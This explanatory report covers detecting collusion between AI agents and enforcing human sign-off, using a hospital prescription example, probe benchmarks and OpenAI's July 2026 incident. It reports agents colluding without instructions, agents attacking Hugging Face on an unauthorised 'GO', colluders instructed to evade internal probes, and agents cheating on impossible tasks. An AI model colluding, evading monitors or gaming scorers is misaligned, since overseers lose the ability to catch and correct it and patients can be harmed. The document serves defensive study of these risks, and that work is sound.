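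### Why most alerts will be false

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alerts if collusion is rare. Suppose agents at a large hospital make 10,000 hand-offs, of which 10 are collusive. A monitor that catches 95% of the collusive hand-offs and wrongly flags 2% of the others would produce about 200 false alerts and 9 or 10 correct ones.

- **Real alerts:** 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- **False alerts:** 9,990 × 0.02 = 199.8
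- **Share of alerts that are real:** 9.5 / (9.5 + 199.8) = 4.5%, or about 1 in 22

In general, if *p* is the share of hand-offs that are collusive, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Catching more of the collusion hardly changes this. A monitor that caught all 10 cases would still be right only once in 21 alerts. Reducing false alarms does much more:

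| False alarm rate | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 5% |
| 0.2% | 20 | 32% |
| 0.02% | 2 | 83% |

If each alert takes ten minutes to review, 209 alerts take about 35 hours. That may be manageable if the hospital makes 10,000 hand-offs in a month, but if it makes them in a day, it needs four or five people who do nothing else. These reviewers would see about 21 false alerts for every real one, and may start dismissing alerts out of habit. If they dismissed a third of the real ones, the monitor and reviewers together would catch only 63% of the collusion, even though the monitor flagged 95%.

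Figures from a related problem suggest that this is realistic. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which AI models caught about 98% of the cheating in agents' logs but raised about 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. About two in five alerts were therefore real, a much higher share than 1 in 22, though it would fall if cheating were rarer in the logs.

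Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, goes further and argues that chain-of-thought monitoring offers little practical protection, because detecting something in one trace is different from raising useful alerts across millions of traces. He is right about the difference, but his conclusion is too strong for an event like the one he discusses. If a monitor had only a 1% chance of catching each of the 700 or so attacking agents, independently, it would have had a 99.9% chance of catching at least one. The low base rate of collusion is a much bigger problem for monitoring when two agents collude ten times than when hundreds do so at once.

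A second check on each alert can help. If it kept 90% of the real alerts and removed 90% of the false ones, reviewers would get about 29 alerts instead of 209, and nearly a third would be real. But the share of collusion that reaches a person would fall from 95% to about 86%. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with several such stages: probes of the model's internal activity, then a model that reviews the case, an agent that investigates, an automated investigation and finally people. The gains will be smaller if both checks run on the same model and so make the same mistakes.

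Reviewers can also cut their work by grouping alerts by pair of agents. Suppose the 10,000 hand-offs come from 200 pairs with 50 each, and all 10 collusive ones come from a single pair. An ordinary pair would produce one false alert on average, while the colluding pair would produce about ten. A reviewer could start with that pair and ignore most of the rest. In practice, false alerts cluster too. A ward that really runs short of tablets every week would also produce many alerts, so the reviewer would still need the independent stock count.

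### Telling collusion from teamwork

Most of those false alerts will be about agents cooperating as they should. One of Colosseum's examples of collusion without instructions is a private message in which an agent claims a job that suits it, suggests that its partner take another, and adds, "Let's avoid duplicates and cover more ground!" In an office chat, this would look like good teamwork. A score of 2 on the judge's scale means "mild coordination that could be normal cooperation", so an average rise of half a point could consist largely of messages like this one.

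OpenAI faces the same difficulty, and says in its technical report that communication between agents is not inherently a problem. The July board was different because the agents had separate tasks and were not using OpenAI's official tool. A monitor can check both facts without judging motives, if someone has recorded which agents are meant to work together, on what, and through which channel.

This record is the start of a baseline of sanctioned cooperation. For the hospital's agents it might include:

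- the permitted messages, such as shortage reports and requests for another strength,
- the channel for them,
- the share of orders that the doctor agent normally amends at a given level of stock, and
- how often the pharmacy agent normally sends an order back.

A monitor can then look for departures from this pattern rather than for coordination itself. An offer to report shortages when signatures are slow would stand out because it isn't one of the permitted messages. A rise in amendments from 2% to 30% with no change in deliveries would stand out even if every message looked normal. Counting messages is not enough, because serious cases can become more common while the total stays flat, as happened in OpenAI's training run.

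If the hospital takes its baseline from last month's records, and the agents had already drifted into avoiding signatures, the baseline will include that drift. A period in which clinicians signed every amendment would be safer. Alternatively, the hospital could replay the same orders with a different partner, such as a simple program that reports stock directly from the count. If the doctor agent amends 30% of orders with its usual partner and 5% with the program, the partnership is probably causing the extra amendments. Colosseum's comparison runs use the same idea.

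Comparison runs can be ambiguous. Colosseum's private channel gave two agents both secrecy and an extra place to talk, and the team acknowledges that it cannot fully separate the two effects. Giving the pair an extra channel that everyone can read would help separate them. If the pair gained just as much with the open channel, the benefit would come from having another place to plan, and there would be less reason to call it collusion.

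Some cases will stay unclear even with a good baseline. Two agents may find an unplanned way to handle shortages that is faster, helps patients, and happens to involve fewer signatures. A statistical monitor can flag the change, but a person has to decide whether the hospital wants it. The joined trace is more useful here than a score for suspicious behaviour, because it shows that person which orders went out without a signature.

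## Can collusion be seen inside the models?

A monitor that reads messages and chains of thought can only find what agents write down. Some researchers look instead at the numbers a model computes while it reads and writes, because these may show collusion that the text doesn't.

### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into pieces called tokens and processes them through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. In the open model Qwen3-32B, each list has 5,120 numbers, and there are 64 layers. A token's activations depend on all the text up to that point, so they can carry information that never appears in the model's output.

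A linear probe is a simple classifier that turns such a list into one score. It multiplies each activation *z* by a fixed weight *d* and adds up the results:

*s* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + …

To find the weights, researchers collect activations from agents they know to be colluding and agents they know to be honest, and a program picks the weights that best separate the two groups. For example, with only two activations and weights of 0.8 and −0.6, an agent with activations of 2 and −1 would score 2.2, and one with activations of 0 and 1 would score −0.6.

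Researchers first used probes like this to look for deception by single models. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report that such probes can rely on misleading patterns and flag honest answers as deceptive. They recommend a separate probe for each kind of deception.

### Why one agent's score is not enough

A high score for one agent might be noise, or the agent might be deceiving people on its own. Collusion takes at least two agents, and the monitor usually has no information about which ones.

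Rose and colleagues, at Oxford's Witt Lab, tried five ways of combining readings from four agents:

- take the highest score,
- subtract the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest,
- train a classifier on four summary figures, such as the spread of the scores and their average,
- train a classifier on all four agents' activations, sorted by score, or
- skip the probe and measure how similar the agents' activations are to each other.

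How the agents' scores are combined affects whether a monitor can distinguish a colluding pair from a single outlier. With scores of 3, 3, 0 and 0, two agents stand apart from the others, while with 3, 1, 1 and 1, only one does. The highest score is 3 in both cases, but the difference between the average of the top two and the average of the bottom two is 3 in the first case and 1 in the second. However, using this difference assumes there are exactly two colluders, and in real use the number would be unknown.

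### The Oxford tests

The team's benchmark, NARCBench, has three parts. The first contains 50 committee scenarios from 17 fields, in which four agents discuss two options and vote. Each scenario has an honest run and a run in which two agents have a private channel and instructions to collude. In one scenario, the committee decides who gets a liver transplant, and the colluders push for the patient favoured by the hospital's biggest financial donor. The team kept only the 36 collusion runs in which the pair showed signs of coordinating and both voted as instructed.

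The second part has six new kinds of work, including code review, stock recommendations and news writing. In the code review task, an author and a reviewer work together to get a security flaw approved.

The third part covers messages between agents that carry a hidden meaning outsiders don't notice. In 20 games of blackjack, one agent counts cards and uses ordinary table talk to secretly tell a teammate when to bet more. Another 20 games have only honest players.

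The team trained its probes on the committees alone and applied them unchanged to the other two parts. It measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen colluding run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Suppose three colluding runs score 9, 7 and 4, and three honest runs score 6, 3 and 2. The colluding run scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

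The table shows the result for the best of the five methods, with the average of all five in brackets:

| Model | Committees | New kinds of work | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.00 | 0.93 (0.87) | 1.00 (1.00) |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.88 (0.78) | 1.00 (1.00) |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 1.00 | 0.86 (0.75) | 1.00 (0.92) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.00 | 0.72 (0.64) | 0.99 (0.71) |

The committee figures come from fields that the team left out of training. GPT-OSS-20B produced usable collusion in only three of the six excluded fields.

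The best-method figures somewhat overstate how well detection would work in practice, because the best method was chosen after the results were known. A hospital would have to choose one beforehand, and a method that works well in one case can fail in another. Comparing activations directly scored 0.99 for GPT-OSS-20B at blackjack but only 0.48 for Qwen3-32B on the new kinds of work. Collusion was also harder to detect in larger groups. With two colluders in a group of eight agents instead of four, Qwen3-32B's best result on the new kinds of work fell from 0.88 to 0.64, though blackjack stayed at 1.00.

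A method can also have a good AUROC and still work poorly as an alarm. On the new kinds of work, with a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, the best method caught only 38% of collusion on Llama-3.1-70B. At the rate of collusion in the earlier example, 10 cases in 10,000 hand-offs, only about one alert in 27 would be real. The 38% is also uncertain, because there were only a few dozen honest runs, so a single false alarm would exceed the 1% limit.

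Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*, the university's news item, compares the probes with a model that reads the table talk. Claude Sonnet 5, asked to look for anything suspicious, flagged every blackjack game, honest or not. The paper's appendix is kinder to text monitors:

| What Claude Sonnet 5 received | Colluding games caught, of 20 | False alarms, of 20 |
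|---|---|---|
| A general instruction to look for suspicious behaviour | 20 | 20 |
| A description of the card-counting threat | 19 | 9 |
| The description and examples of card counting | 20 | 0 |
| Examples of committee collusion only | 11 | 0 |

The last row is the fairest comparison, since the probes' examples also came only from committees. The probes did much better than Claude in that row, but a monitor told what to look for can do as well as the probes by reading the text.

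### Do probes detect collusion or the order to collude?

In all these tests, only the colluders had instructions to collude, so a probe could score well by detecting the instructions, whether or not an agent followed them.

As a precaution, Rose's team varied the wording across scenarios and gave all four agents an identical final question. It also trained a probe to separate two random groups of honest agents, and the probe failed, as it should. But the colluders still had different standing instructions from the honest agents, and these also affect the activations. Comparing honest agents with each other can't measure that effect.

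In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) ran 2,500 committee discussions based on the Oxford scenarios, using the smaller model Qwen3-14B. Some agents received both an instruction to collude and a note saying they had decided to refuse. A probe built with the Oxford method separated colluders from these refusers with an AUROC of 0.46, which is no better than guessing.

They then trained a stronger probe with refusers among its honest examples, and it separated the two perfectly. But when they removed the instruction, the note and the private messages from the text the model was processing, the AUROC fell to 0.61. In three repeats with another task or other models, it fell to between 0.75 and 0.80. Some of this drop may have come from giving the probe unfamiliar input, but the instruction seems to account for most of the original success.

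The timing of the test also matters, because a program that only checks whether anyone voted for the colluders' option scores 0.99 after the vote but has no votes to check beforehand. The Oxford committee scores came from after the vote. When Mohsin and Rahman scored every attempt before the vote and allowed 1% false alarms, the Oxford recipe caught 6% of attempts and their stronger probe caught 86%.

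Some trace of the agents' own decisions remained. The researchers gave agents the collusion instruction, told them they could choose whether to follow it, and trained a probe to distinguish those that joined from those that refused. The probe could still tell them apart after the instruction was removed, with an AUROC of 0.73. When used as an alarm, it caught 45% of attempts, and more training examples didn't help.

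In another test, the researchers trained some agents on colluders' replies instead of instructing any agent to collude. This put the goal in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The stronger probe distinguished these agents from honest ones almost perfectly, with a score of 0.995, but at its usual threshold it also flagged between 21% and 28% of the honest groups.

If a stranger had planted a secret instruction or goal in the pharmacy agent, a probe that responds to it could be valuable. The probe is less useful for instructions the hospital wrote, since the hospital can read them. In the tacit version of the prescription example, nobody gives either agent a collusive instruction.

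Looking inside the models has one clear advantage over reading the discussion. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote, so a text monitor had almost nothing to find. That advantage shrank when the researchers told colluders about the internal monitor and asked them to evade it. The share of attempts caught fell from 87% to 55%, although resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss.

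### Few natural cases to learn from

Rose and colleagues tested whether probes work on collusion that nobody ordered, using a setup from an earlier study. Two agents had to accept or reject each other's work, but a software fault stopped them from sending enough information to check it properly. The team counted it as collusion when agents accepted the work anyway, which happened in 229 of 480 rounds. The agents mentioned coordinating in their written justifications or reflections in only two of those rounds.

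Three of the five methods did no better than guessing, and the best reached 0.73. When Mohsin and Rahman tried their probe on episodes released with the same earlier study, it also did no better than guessing. A simple word-counting program reached 0.89 on those episodes because the agents discussed the collusion openly.

The weak results may be partly due to how the examples were labeled. Rose's team says it can't tell whether its agents colluded deliberately or just judged poorly. The difference hardly matters for human approval, but it matters a lot for a probe, because the examples labeled as collusion need to have something in common.

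Natural cases of collusion are also hard to produce. The Oxford team imitated part of the OpenAI incident by letting agents find a request for help on a shared message board. In 1,152 runs, only four agents posted a solution. The real incident involved far more agents, but most ran on an internal research model, so outsiders cannot compute their activations.

### Information that only the group carries

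A statistical approach, which doesn't need activations, tests whether the agents' combined behaviour carries information that no single agent's behaviour does. Unlike the causal test for whether a group is one agent, it can work from records of past behaviour.

Suppose the doctor agent amends half of all orders and the pharmacy agent releases half, independently of each other. An unsigned medicine goes out only when both happen, which is a quarter of the time. Information theory measures, in bits, how much knowing one fact reduces uncertainty about another. One bit settles a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Knowing what one agent did gives 0.31 bits about whether an unsigned medicine went out. Knowing what both did settles the question, which takes only 0.81 bits because the two answers aren't equally likely.

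The part that comes only from seeing both is called synergy:

synergy = joint information − first agent's information − second agent's information + overlap

Overlap is information that either agent alone would give, which the formula would otherwise subtract twice. Here the synergy is 0.81 − 0.31 − 0.31 + overlap, or 0.19 bits plus the overlap. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) explains that there is no universally preferable way to measure overlap. In this case it could be anywhere from 0 to 0.31 bits, so the synergy is between 0.19 and 0.50 bits.

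Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used this idea to study groups of ten agents playing a guessing game. Each agent picked a number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate or see each other's guesses, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all reacted the same way, the total would swing above and below the target, so they needed to behave differently from one another.

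One of Riedl's measures calculates synergy for each pair of agents, using their current guesses to predict their next ones. Another looks at the whole group. Let *V* be the group's error, *X*ₖ the guess of agent *k*, and I(A; B) the number of bits that A gives about B. The measure is

I(*V* now; *V* next) − [I(*X*₁ now; *V* next) + … + I(*X*₁₀ now; *V* next)].

A positive value means that the group's error predicts its own future better than the individual guesses do when their information is added up.

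Positive values can also arise by chance or because every agent follows the same feedback. Riedl therefore compared the results with shuffled data. One shuffle swapped guesses between agents, which breaks any lasting roles. Another disrupted the timing between them. Riedl also compared the results with those of simple programs that each searched for the number without adapting to the others.

The main experiment had 600 groups running on GPT-4.1, divided equally among three prompts. The first gave only the rules, the second added a personality for each agent, and the third also asked agents to think about what the others might do. Riedl found synergy under all three, but the guesses of three agents taken together reliably predicted the group's next error only under the third prompt. Yet success rates didn't differ significantly between prompts. Groups did better when they had both synergy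 and overlap, which Riedl interprets as different roles combined with a common goal.

This is decent evidence that agents can coordinate without messages, but the method would be poor at detecting coordination in a single group. On the whole-group measure, only about 3.5% of groups had a statistically significant result on their own, when chance should produce about 5%. The evidence came from pooling hundreds of groups. The pairwise measure did better, with significant results in about 32% of groups. Some results also changed with how Riedl sorted the guesses and corrected for shared trends, and all the results come from a single game.

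Riedl and Rosas note that the full calculation becomes intractable with six or more agents. Researchers therefore usually study pairs or triples, which can miss patterns that involve more agents.

Agents can have synergy without colluding, as good teams do. The prescription calculation gives the same answer whether the agents colluded or misunderstood a label. Some collusion may also involve very little synergy. If two sellers always charge identical prices, an investigator learns no more from seeing both prices than from seeing one. A test for synergy could therefore miss copies of one model that collude by making the same choices.

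### Who can look inside?

To combine probe readings from several agents, a monitor needs access to every agent's activations. Developers have this access for their own models, as does anyone who runs an open-weight model (one whose weights are public). A hospital that ran both agents on such a model could use probes. If it rented the doctor agent from one company and the pharmacy agent from another, neither company would normally see the other's activations, and the hospital wouldn't see either set.

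The companies could each run a probe and send the hospital only the score, but a 3 from one might not mean the same as a 3 from the other. Mohsin and Rahman found a similar problem within a single model. When they moved a probe between committees and code review, a threshold set for 1% false alarms produced 2.5% in one direction and 4.0% in the other. Comparing activations directly is even harder, because Qwen3-32B's are lists of 5,120 numbers and GPT-OSS-120B's are lists of 2,880, and there is no reason to expect the same position to mean the same thing in both.

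Full access wouldn't solve the accidental version of the prescription example. Neither agent has a collusive goal, so even a perfect collusion probe would detect nothing and the unsigned order would still go out.

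## How can human approval be made to hold across several agents?

Order 2 went out unsigned because the records system copied the "reviewed" mark to it and the pharmacy agent checked for that mark instead of a signature. The hospital can fix both faults with ordinary software, without looking inside either agent.

### Tying the signature to one order

When a clinician signs an order, the software can compute a hash (a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint) from the patient, drug, strength, quantity and directions. The signature covers that hash, so if anyone changes 5 mg to 10 mg, the hash changes and the signature is no longer valid.

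The repaired example runs like this:

1. Clinician: sign(order 1). The signature covers the hash of order 1.
2. Pharmacy agent: report shortage(order 1).
3. Doctor agent: amend(order 1 → order 2). The software cancels the signature on order 1 and saves order 2 as an unsigned draft.
4. Clinician: compares the two orders on one screen, next to a stock count that doesn't come from the pharmacy agent, and signs order 2 or rejects it.
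5. Dispensing software: computes the hash of the order that is about to go out, checks it against the signature, marks the signature as used and unlocks the medicine.

Cancelling the old signature in step 3 prevents the patient from getting both orders. Step 5 has to be code that the pharmacy agent cannot skip. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) points out that a model can ignore a prompt telling it to ask before it acts, so such a prompt is not equivalent to a gate outside the model.

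The software must also check that a signature is unused and mark it as used in one indivisible step. If it marks the signature a moment after checking, two copies of the pharmacy agent could request the same order in the same second, both requests would pass, and the patient would get a double supply. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes the same precaution for spending, where the software reserves the amount against the person's limits before it issues a single-use credential. It also describes a Google payment protocol in which the user signs a mandate tied by hash to the contents of the transaction.

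US rules on electronic prescriptions for controlled drugs already resemble this. The eCFR, the online text of federal regulations, requires a prescription to include details such as the drug, strength, quantity and directions. The software must not let anyone alter these details once the practitioner has marked the prescription as ready for signing. If a prescription arrives with the practitioner's own digital signature, the pharmacy's software must verify the signature and check that the certificate behind it is still valid (GPO, 2014).

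The hospital still has to choose which details the signature covers. It can leave the manufacturer and packet size out of the hash, so changing them needs no new signature. A clinician can also sign an alternative in advance, such as "10 mg once a day if 5 mg tablets run out". The doctor agent could then make the switch immediately, and a clinician would already have considered it for that patient.

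None of this helps if the clinician signs order 2 because of a false shortage report, so step 4 includes an independent stock count. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) points out that a signature is only evidence of what someone released and who authorised it.

### Rules that depend on what has already happened

An ordinary permission is the same at nine o'clock and at noon. The repaired rule depends on the order's history, because the same request to dispense is allowed after a signature and forbidden after an amendment. The software can enforce this by keeping a state for every order:

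| State of the order | Event | New state |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | A clinician signs | Signed |
| Signed | Anyone amends | Draft |
| Signed | The software releases the medicine | Released |

It does not release an order in any other state. Each amendment sends the order back to draft, so the chain of small changes from order 1 to order 4 can no longer happen without a clinician.

Muruaga's system applies this idea more widely. It records the kinds of action an agent takes in a session and blocks any action that would complete a forbidden combination. For example, an agent might be allowed to read confidential files and to send email outside the company, but not to do both in one session. Muruaga proves that no forbidden outcome can occur if each one requires a pair of actions that the system forbids in combination, and the system processes requests one at a time.

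The proof depends heavily on that list. On a public set of 544 simulated data thefts, the system blocked every attempt with the full list, but 39.9% succeeded when Muruaga removed one pair. The same test set includes 510 attacks that need only one harmful action. Even with the full list, 60.4% of these got through, because a rule about combinations can't catch an agent that does harm in one permitted step.

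The protection also reduced the share of tasks completed. Across 949 tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6, that share fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused everything that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved those actions. The checks took less than a millisecond. The tasks were synthetic, and Muruaga both built and tested the system.

Muruaga's system starts a new history with each session, so it misses a forbidden combination whose steps fall in different sessions. A hospital should attach the history to the order and the patient instead. An order might pass through several sessions of both agents in a day, and a limit on the patient's total daily dose has to apply across all of them.

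### Credentials that show who delegated what

A signature shows that a clinician approved an order. The pharmacy's software may also need to know which agent is asking and who put it to work. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose three linked digital tokens for this:

- a user token, which identifies the person,
- an agent token, which identifies the agent and can describe its limits, and
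- a delegation token, which the person signs, and which refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do, until when, and how to check whether the person has withdrawn permission.

At the hospital, a senior clinician might sign a delegation token that lets the doctor agent draft and amend orders for one ward until 6 p.m., but not sign them. Any system the agent contacts could verify these permissions itself.

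South and colleagues give a medical example of what can go wrong without such tokens. An agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with credentials that don't list its limitations, so the portal treats it as a physician and gives it the full record, including a specialist's video assessment that the agent cannot process. The agent diagnoses from the text alone and adds a standard caveat that it did not use all the information, but the physician overlooks the caveat. If the credentials had shown that the agent could read only text, the portal could have prompted a person to review the video.

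Passing authority from one agent to another is harder. Muruaga's rule is that the second agent gets only the permissions that both agents have. Suppose the doctor agent may read and amend orders and the pharmacy agent may read and dispense them. A request from the doctor agent then carries

{read, amend} ∩ {read, dispense} = {read},

and the pharmacy agent may not dispense anything on the strength of it. This is the right answer, because the doctor agent never had the power to release a medicine and so cannot pass it on. The permission has to come from the clinician's signature on the order, and the doctor agent only delivers it.

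The tools for this are immature. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that when one agent delegates to a second and the second to a third, no standard ready for real use lets every service in the chain trace the authority back to a person. *HDP* (2026) proposes a token to fill this gap. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* finds that the early proposals mostly agree on preserving the whole delegation chain, narrowing the permissions at each step, tying them to one task and leaving evidence for an audit. It describes this agreement as a shared intuition among a few sources, not a settled consensus. A single hospital that runs both agents has an easier job because it can issue and check all the tokens itself.

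Withdrawing permission is also harder when one agent works for several people. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme called VERA, in which a shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent chain of authority remains valid. That makes sense for a pharmacy agent that serves ten wards, because one ward's withdrawal shouldn't cut off the other nine. The same rule would be wrong for a single order. If the clinician who signed the order withdraws the signature, the agent's permission to work for other clinicians should not keep the order valid.

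### Can a checker agent replace the clinician?

A hospital short of clinicians might want a checker agent to review amended orders instead. Whether this is safe depends on how often the checker makes the same mistakes as the doctor agent.

Suppose 2% of orders are wrong. If the checker misses 5% of the wrong ones, then 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1% of all orders are wrong and get past it, or 10 in 10,000. If it shares the doctor agent's blind spots and misses 60%, the share rises to 0.02 × 0.6 = 1.2%, or 120 in 10,000.

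Adding more checkers helps much less when they share blind spots. Suppose the doctor agent makes 200 errors in 10,000 orders and the checker misses 60% of them. If the checker misses every error of the kind that the doctor agent cannot recognise, and 5% of the rest, about 58% of the errors must be of that kind. A second checker on the same model would miss those too, so about 116 errors would still get through. Two checkers that each miss 5% of errors independently would let through one error in every 20,000 orders.

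When a hospital's checker agent often agrees with its doctor agent, the orders may be good or the two agents may share blind spots. To tell which, the hospital needs people to review a sample of orders without seeing either agent's opinion.

Even an excellent checker would not satisfy an approval rule that names a clinician. The rule determines who is responsible as well as how many errors get through, and a hospital that wants to change who decides should do so openly, as Utah did. A checker can still select what a person needs to review. OpenAI's coding tool Codex has a similar feature, in which a second model reviews actions that need extra permissions and either blocks them or asks the user. In preliminary tests on records from the Hugging Face incident, the second model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

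### An AI doctor under pressure from its assistants

Bashir, Han and Shamszaman (2025), in *Many-to-One Adversarial Consensus*, tested a checker in a setting close to the hospital's. An AI doctor answered 50 questions about common medicines after hearing from four AI assistants, all instructed to recommend the same wrong treatment. In one case, lisinopril was the right answer for high blood pressure, but the assistants cited invented "updated protocols" in favour of hydroxyzine, an antihistamine. The main runs used the model Llama-3.3-70B.

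| How the AI doctor decided | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| A program adopted any treatment that more than three assistants recommended | 100% |
| The model had instructions to respect the majority | 98% |
| The model had no instruction about the majority | 98% |
| The model had instructions to respect the majority, and a verifier checked its answer | 0% |

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The result in the first row follows from the program's own rule, since all four assistants agreed. In the last row, the verifier had the correct answers, so it could hardly fail.

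Some of the 98% in the third row may be the independent model's ordinary disagreement with the answer key rather than a result of pressure from the hostile assistants. Bashir and colleagues counted any departure from the reference answer as harmful, including a different dose, and they report that this doctor often named the right drug with the wrong dose. In a smaller trial with only two assistants, it still failed, while the doctor instructed to respect the majority answered correctly. Pressure from the assistants should have produced the opposite result. The paper's tables include no run without hostile assistants, so they don't show how often the model departs from the answer key on its own.

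A check against an outside reference doesn't depend on how many agents agree. The hospital's dispensing software could compare every dose with the maximum in a drug database, and nothing the two agents had written to each other would affect the result. But order 2 could still pass, because 10 mg a day may be a normal dose and the database doesn't show whether this patient can take it all at once.

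### How the team is arranged

*MedSentry* (Chen, Zhen and colleagues, 2025) tested four ways of arranging a team of agents that advises a clinician. Each team had five agents running on GPT-4o, and the researchers replaced one with an agent instructed to invent evidence and fake agreement. The teams responded to harmful medical requests drawn from a set of 5,000, and another model scored the safety of their responses against the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

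| Arrangement | Fall in score, first 100 tokens | Fall in score, full response |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised, with no leader or common pool | 2.6% | 2.7% |
| Layers, each building on the one before | 3.2% | 4.5% |
| Centralised, with a leader who decides | 6.0% | 3.6% |
| Shared pool that every agent reads and writes | 8.7% | 9.6% |

More rounds of discussion give a dishonest adviser more chances to mislead a team's leader, and they made some teams perform worse. With three rounds instead of one, the centralised team's score fell by 17% to 19%, while the decentralised team's still fell by only 2% to 3%.

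The comparison is flawed because the scoring model read only the final verdict or summary for the centralised and layered teams, but read the whole discussion, including whatever the hostile agent wrote, for the decentralised and shared-pool teams. The latter two are therefore the fairest pair to compare, and the gap between them is large. That gap suggests the hospital should be careful with a notes field that every agent can edit. However, the experiment has one hostile agent and no coalition, and today's models are much stronger than GPT-4o.

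An honest team can also fail because it decides without taking the decisive fact into account, as often happened in Anthropic's test with job candidates. Anthropic says similar human groups fail when the person who has the fact never mentions it, or mentions it but doesn't press the point once the others agree with each other.

An agent that trusts only the majority does badly in the first test. Making agents more willing to believe a lone dissenter would not be a simple fix, though, because an agent that trusts everyone does badly in a companion test. In that test, an agent chose between options such as routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy, while the weaker Sonnet models fell to 62%.

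A single agent with all the facts did better than the groups in the job-candidate test, so giving one checker the full record may work better than having four agents with partial records discuss it. Each agent could submit what it knows about the order to the clinician's approval screen before it sees what the others wrote. A note that the patient tolerates only small doses would then reach the clinician even if three other agents saw no problem.

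### A way to stop and someone to tell

An agent that cannot do its task properly needs an acceptable alternative to cheating. Suppose an agent scores 1 for passing a task, 0 for failing and *s* for stopping and explaining why. Let *p* be its chance of passing honestly and *c* its chance of passing by an improper route without the scorer noticing. An agent that simply follows the score will stop only if

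*s* > *p* and *s* > *c*.

On an impossible task, honest effort never succeeds (*p* = 0), so even a small reward for stopping (*s*) is better for the agent than honest effort. But if cheating works half the time (*c* = 0.5), *s* has to be more than 0.5 to make stopping better than cheating, and the agent will then also give up on tasks that it could have solved 40% of the time. Reducing *c* is therefore the better remedy, and that requires a scorer that looks at how the agent did the task.

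After the July incident, OpenAI began expanding its use of graders that assess how a model completed a task and reward it for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It is also building training exercises that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions, such as the "GO" that one agent took for permission to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI has not yet published results showing how well this works in large groups of agents.

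The hospital could let either agent refer an order to the duty pharmacist and give a reason. The referral should go directly to the pharmacist, because the other agent might not pass it on. The hospital would also have to stop scoring a returned order as a failure, or its agents would have a reason not to refer orders.

A person's decision to stop something has to apply to the task as well as the agent. In the earlier example with four copies of the doctor agent, each copy obeyed the clinician, but the queue gave the order to the next copy. Letting her put a hold on the order itself would fix this. The queue software would then not give the order to any agent until she, or someone with the same authority, lifts the hold.

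### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

OpenAI's plan includes a larger version of that hold. It is building tools that let staff halt tests across the company by agent type or task, without having to find and stop each run. It is also writing down who may pause or end an activity and who may approve restarting it. Unauthorised coordination between agents or between separate runs will now be one of the triggers for escalation.

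OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For its stronger Astra models, it requires this monitoring whenever they use tools. The 30-minute rule for serious alerts still depends on someone responding, so OpenAI is developing a system that automatically ends a test if nobody does.

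These measures interrupted OpenAI's training. The company paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), written before the company's technical report, said it was hard to judge whether the new measures were adequate. In October, METR reported gaps in the monitoring of OpenAI's internal agents, based on tests of the system as it stood in July.

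Most of these changes help staff notice and stop bad behaviour, whereas under the repaired prescription rule nothing happens until a person agrees. A company cannot ask a person to approve every step that thousands of research agents take, but it could reserve a few actions, such as opening a connection to the internet, for a named person and enforce that in code.

### Approvals that nobody reads

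Each approval takes a clinician's time and makes a patient wait. Suppose the hospital handles 10,000 orders a month, agents amend 500 of them, and a clinician needs two minutes to consider a change. Signing the amendments would take about 17 hours a month, while requiring a second signature on every order would take about 333. Waiting can harm patients too, so a hospital would probably want an emergency route, such as letting a human pharmacist release a single dose when the clinician is unavailable.

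The greater danger is that clinicians will keep approving requests without reading them. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", where users who get frequent requests grant permission without a proper review. A similar problem occurs with hospital prescribing software, which warns about drug interactions and unusual doses. Van der Sijs and colleagues' 2006 review, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. Overrides are often correct, since many alerts are irrelevant to the patient, but a clinician who repeatedly dismisses useless warnings is more likely to miss one that matters.

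The earlier arithmetic shows how much reading matters. Suppose a clinician catches 90% of the errors in orders they read and none in orders they sign unread. If they read a share *r* of the orders, the share of all orders that go out wrong is

0.02 × (1 − 0.9*r*).

A clinician who reads every order lets through 0.2%, but one who reads a fifth of them lets through 1.64%, which is worse than the checker with shared blind spots. To do better than that checker, the clinician has to read at least 45% of the orders.

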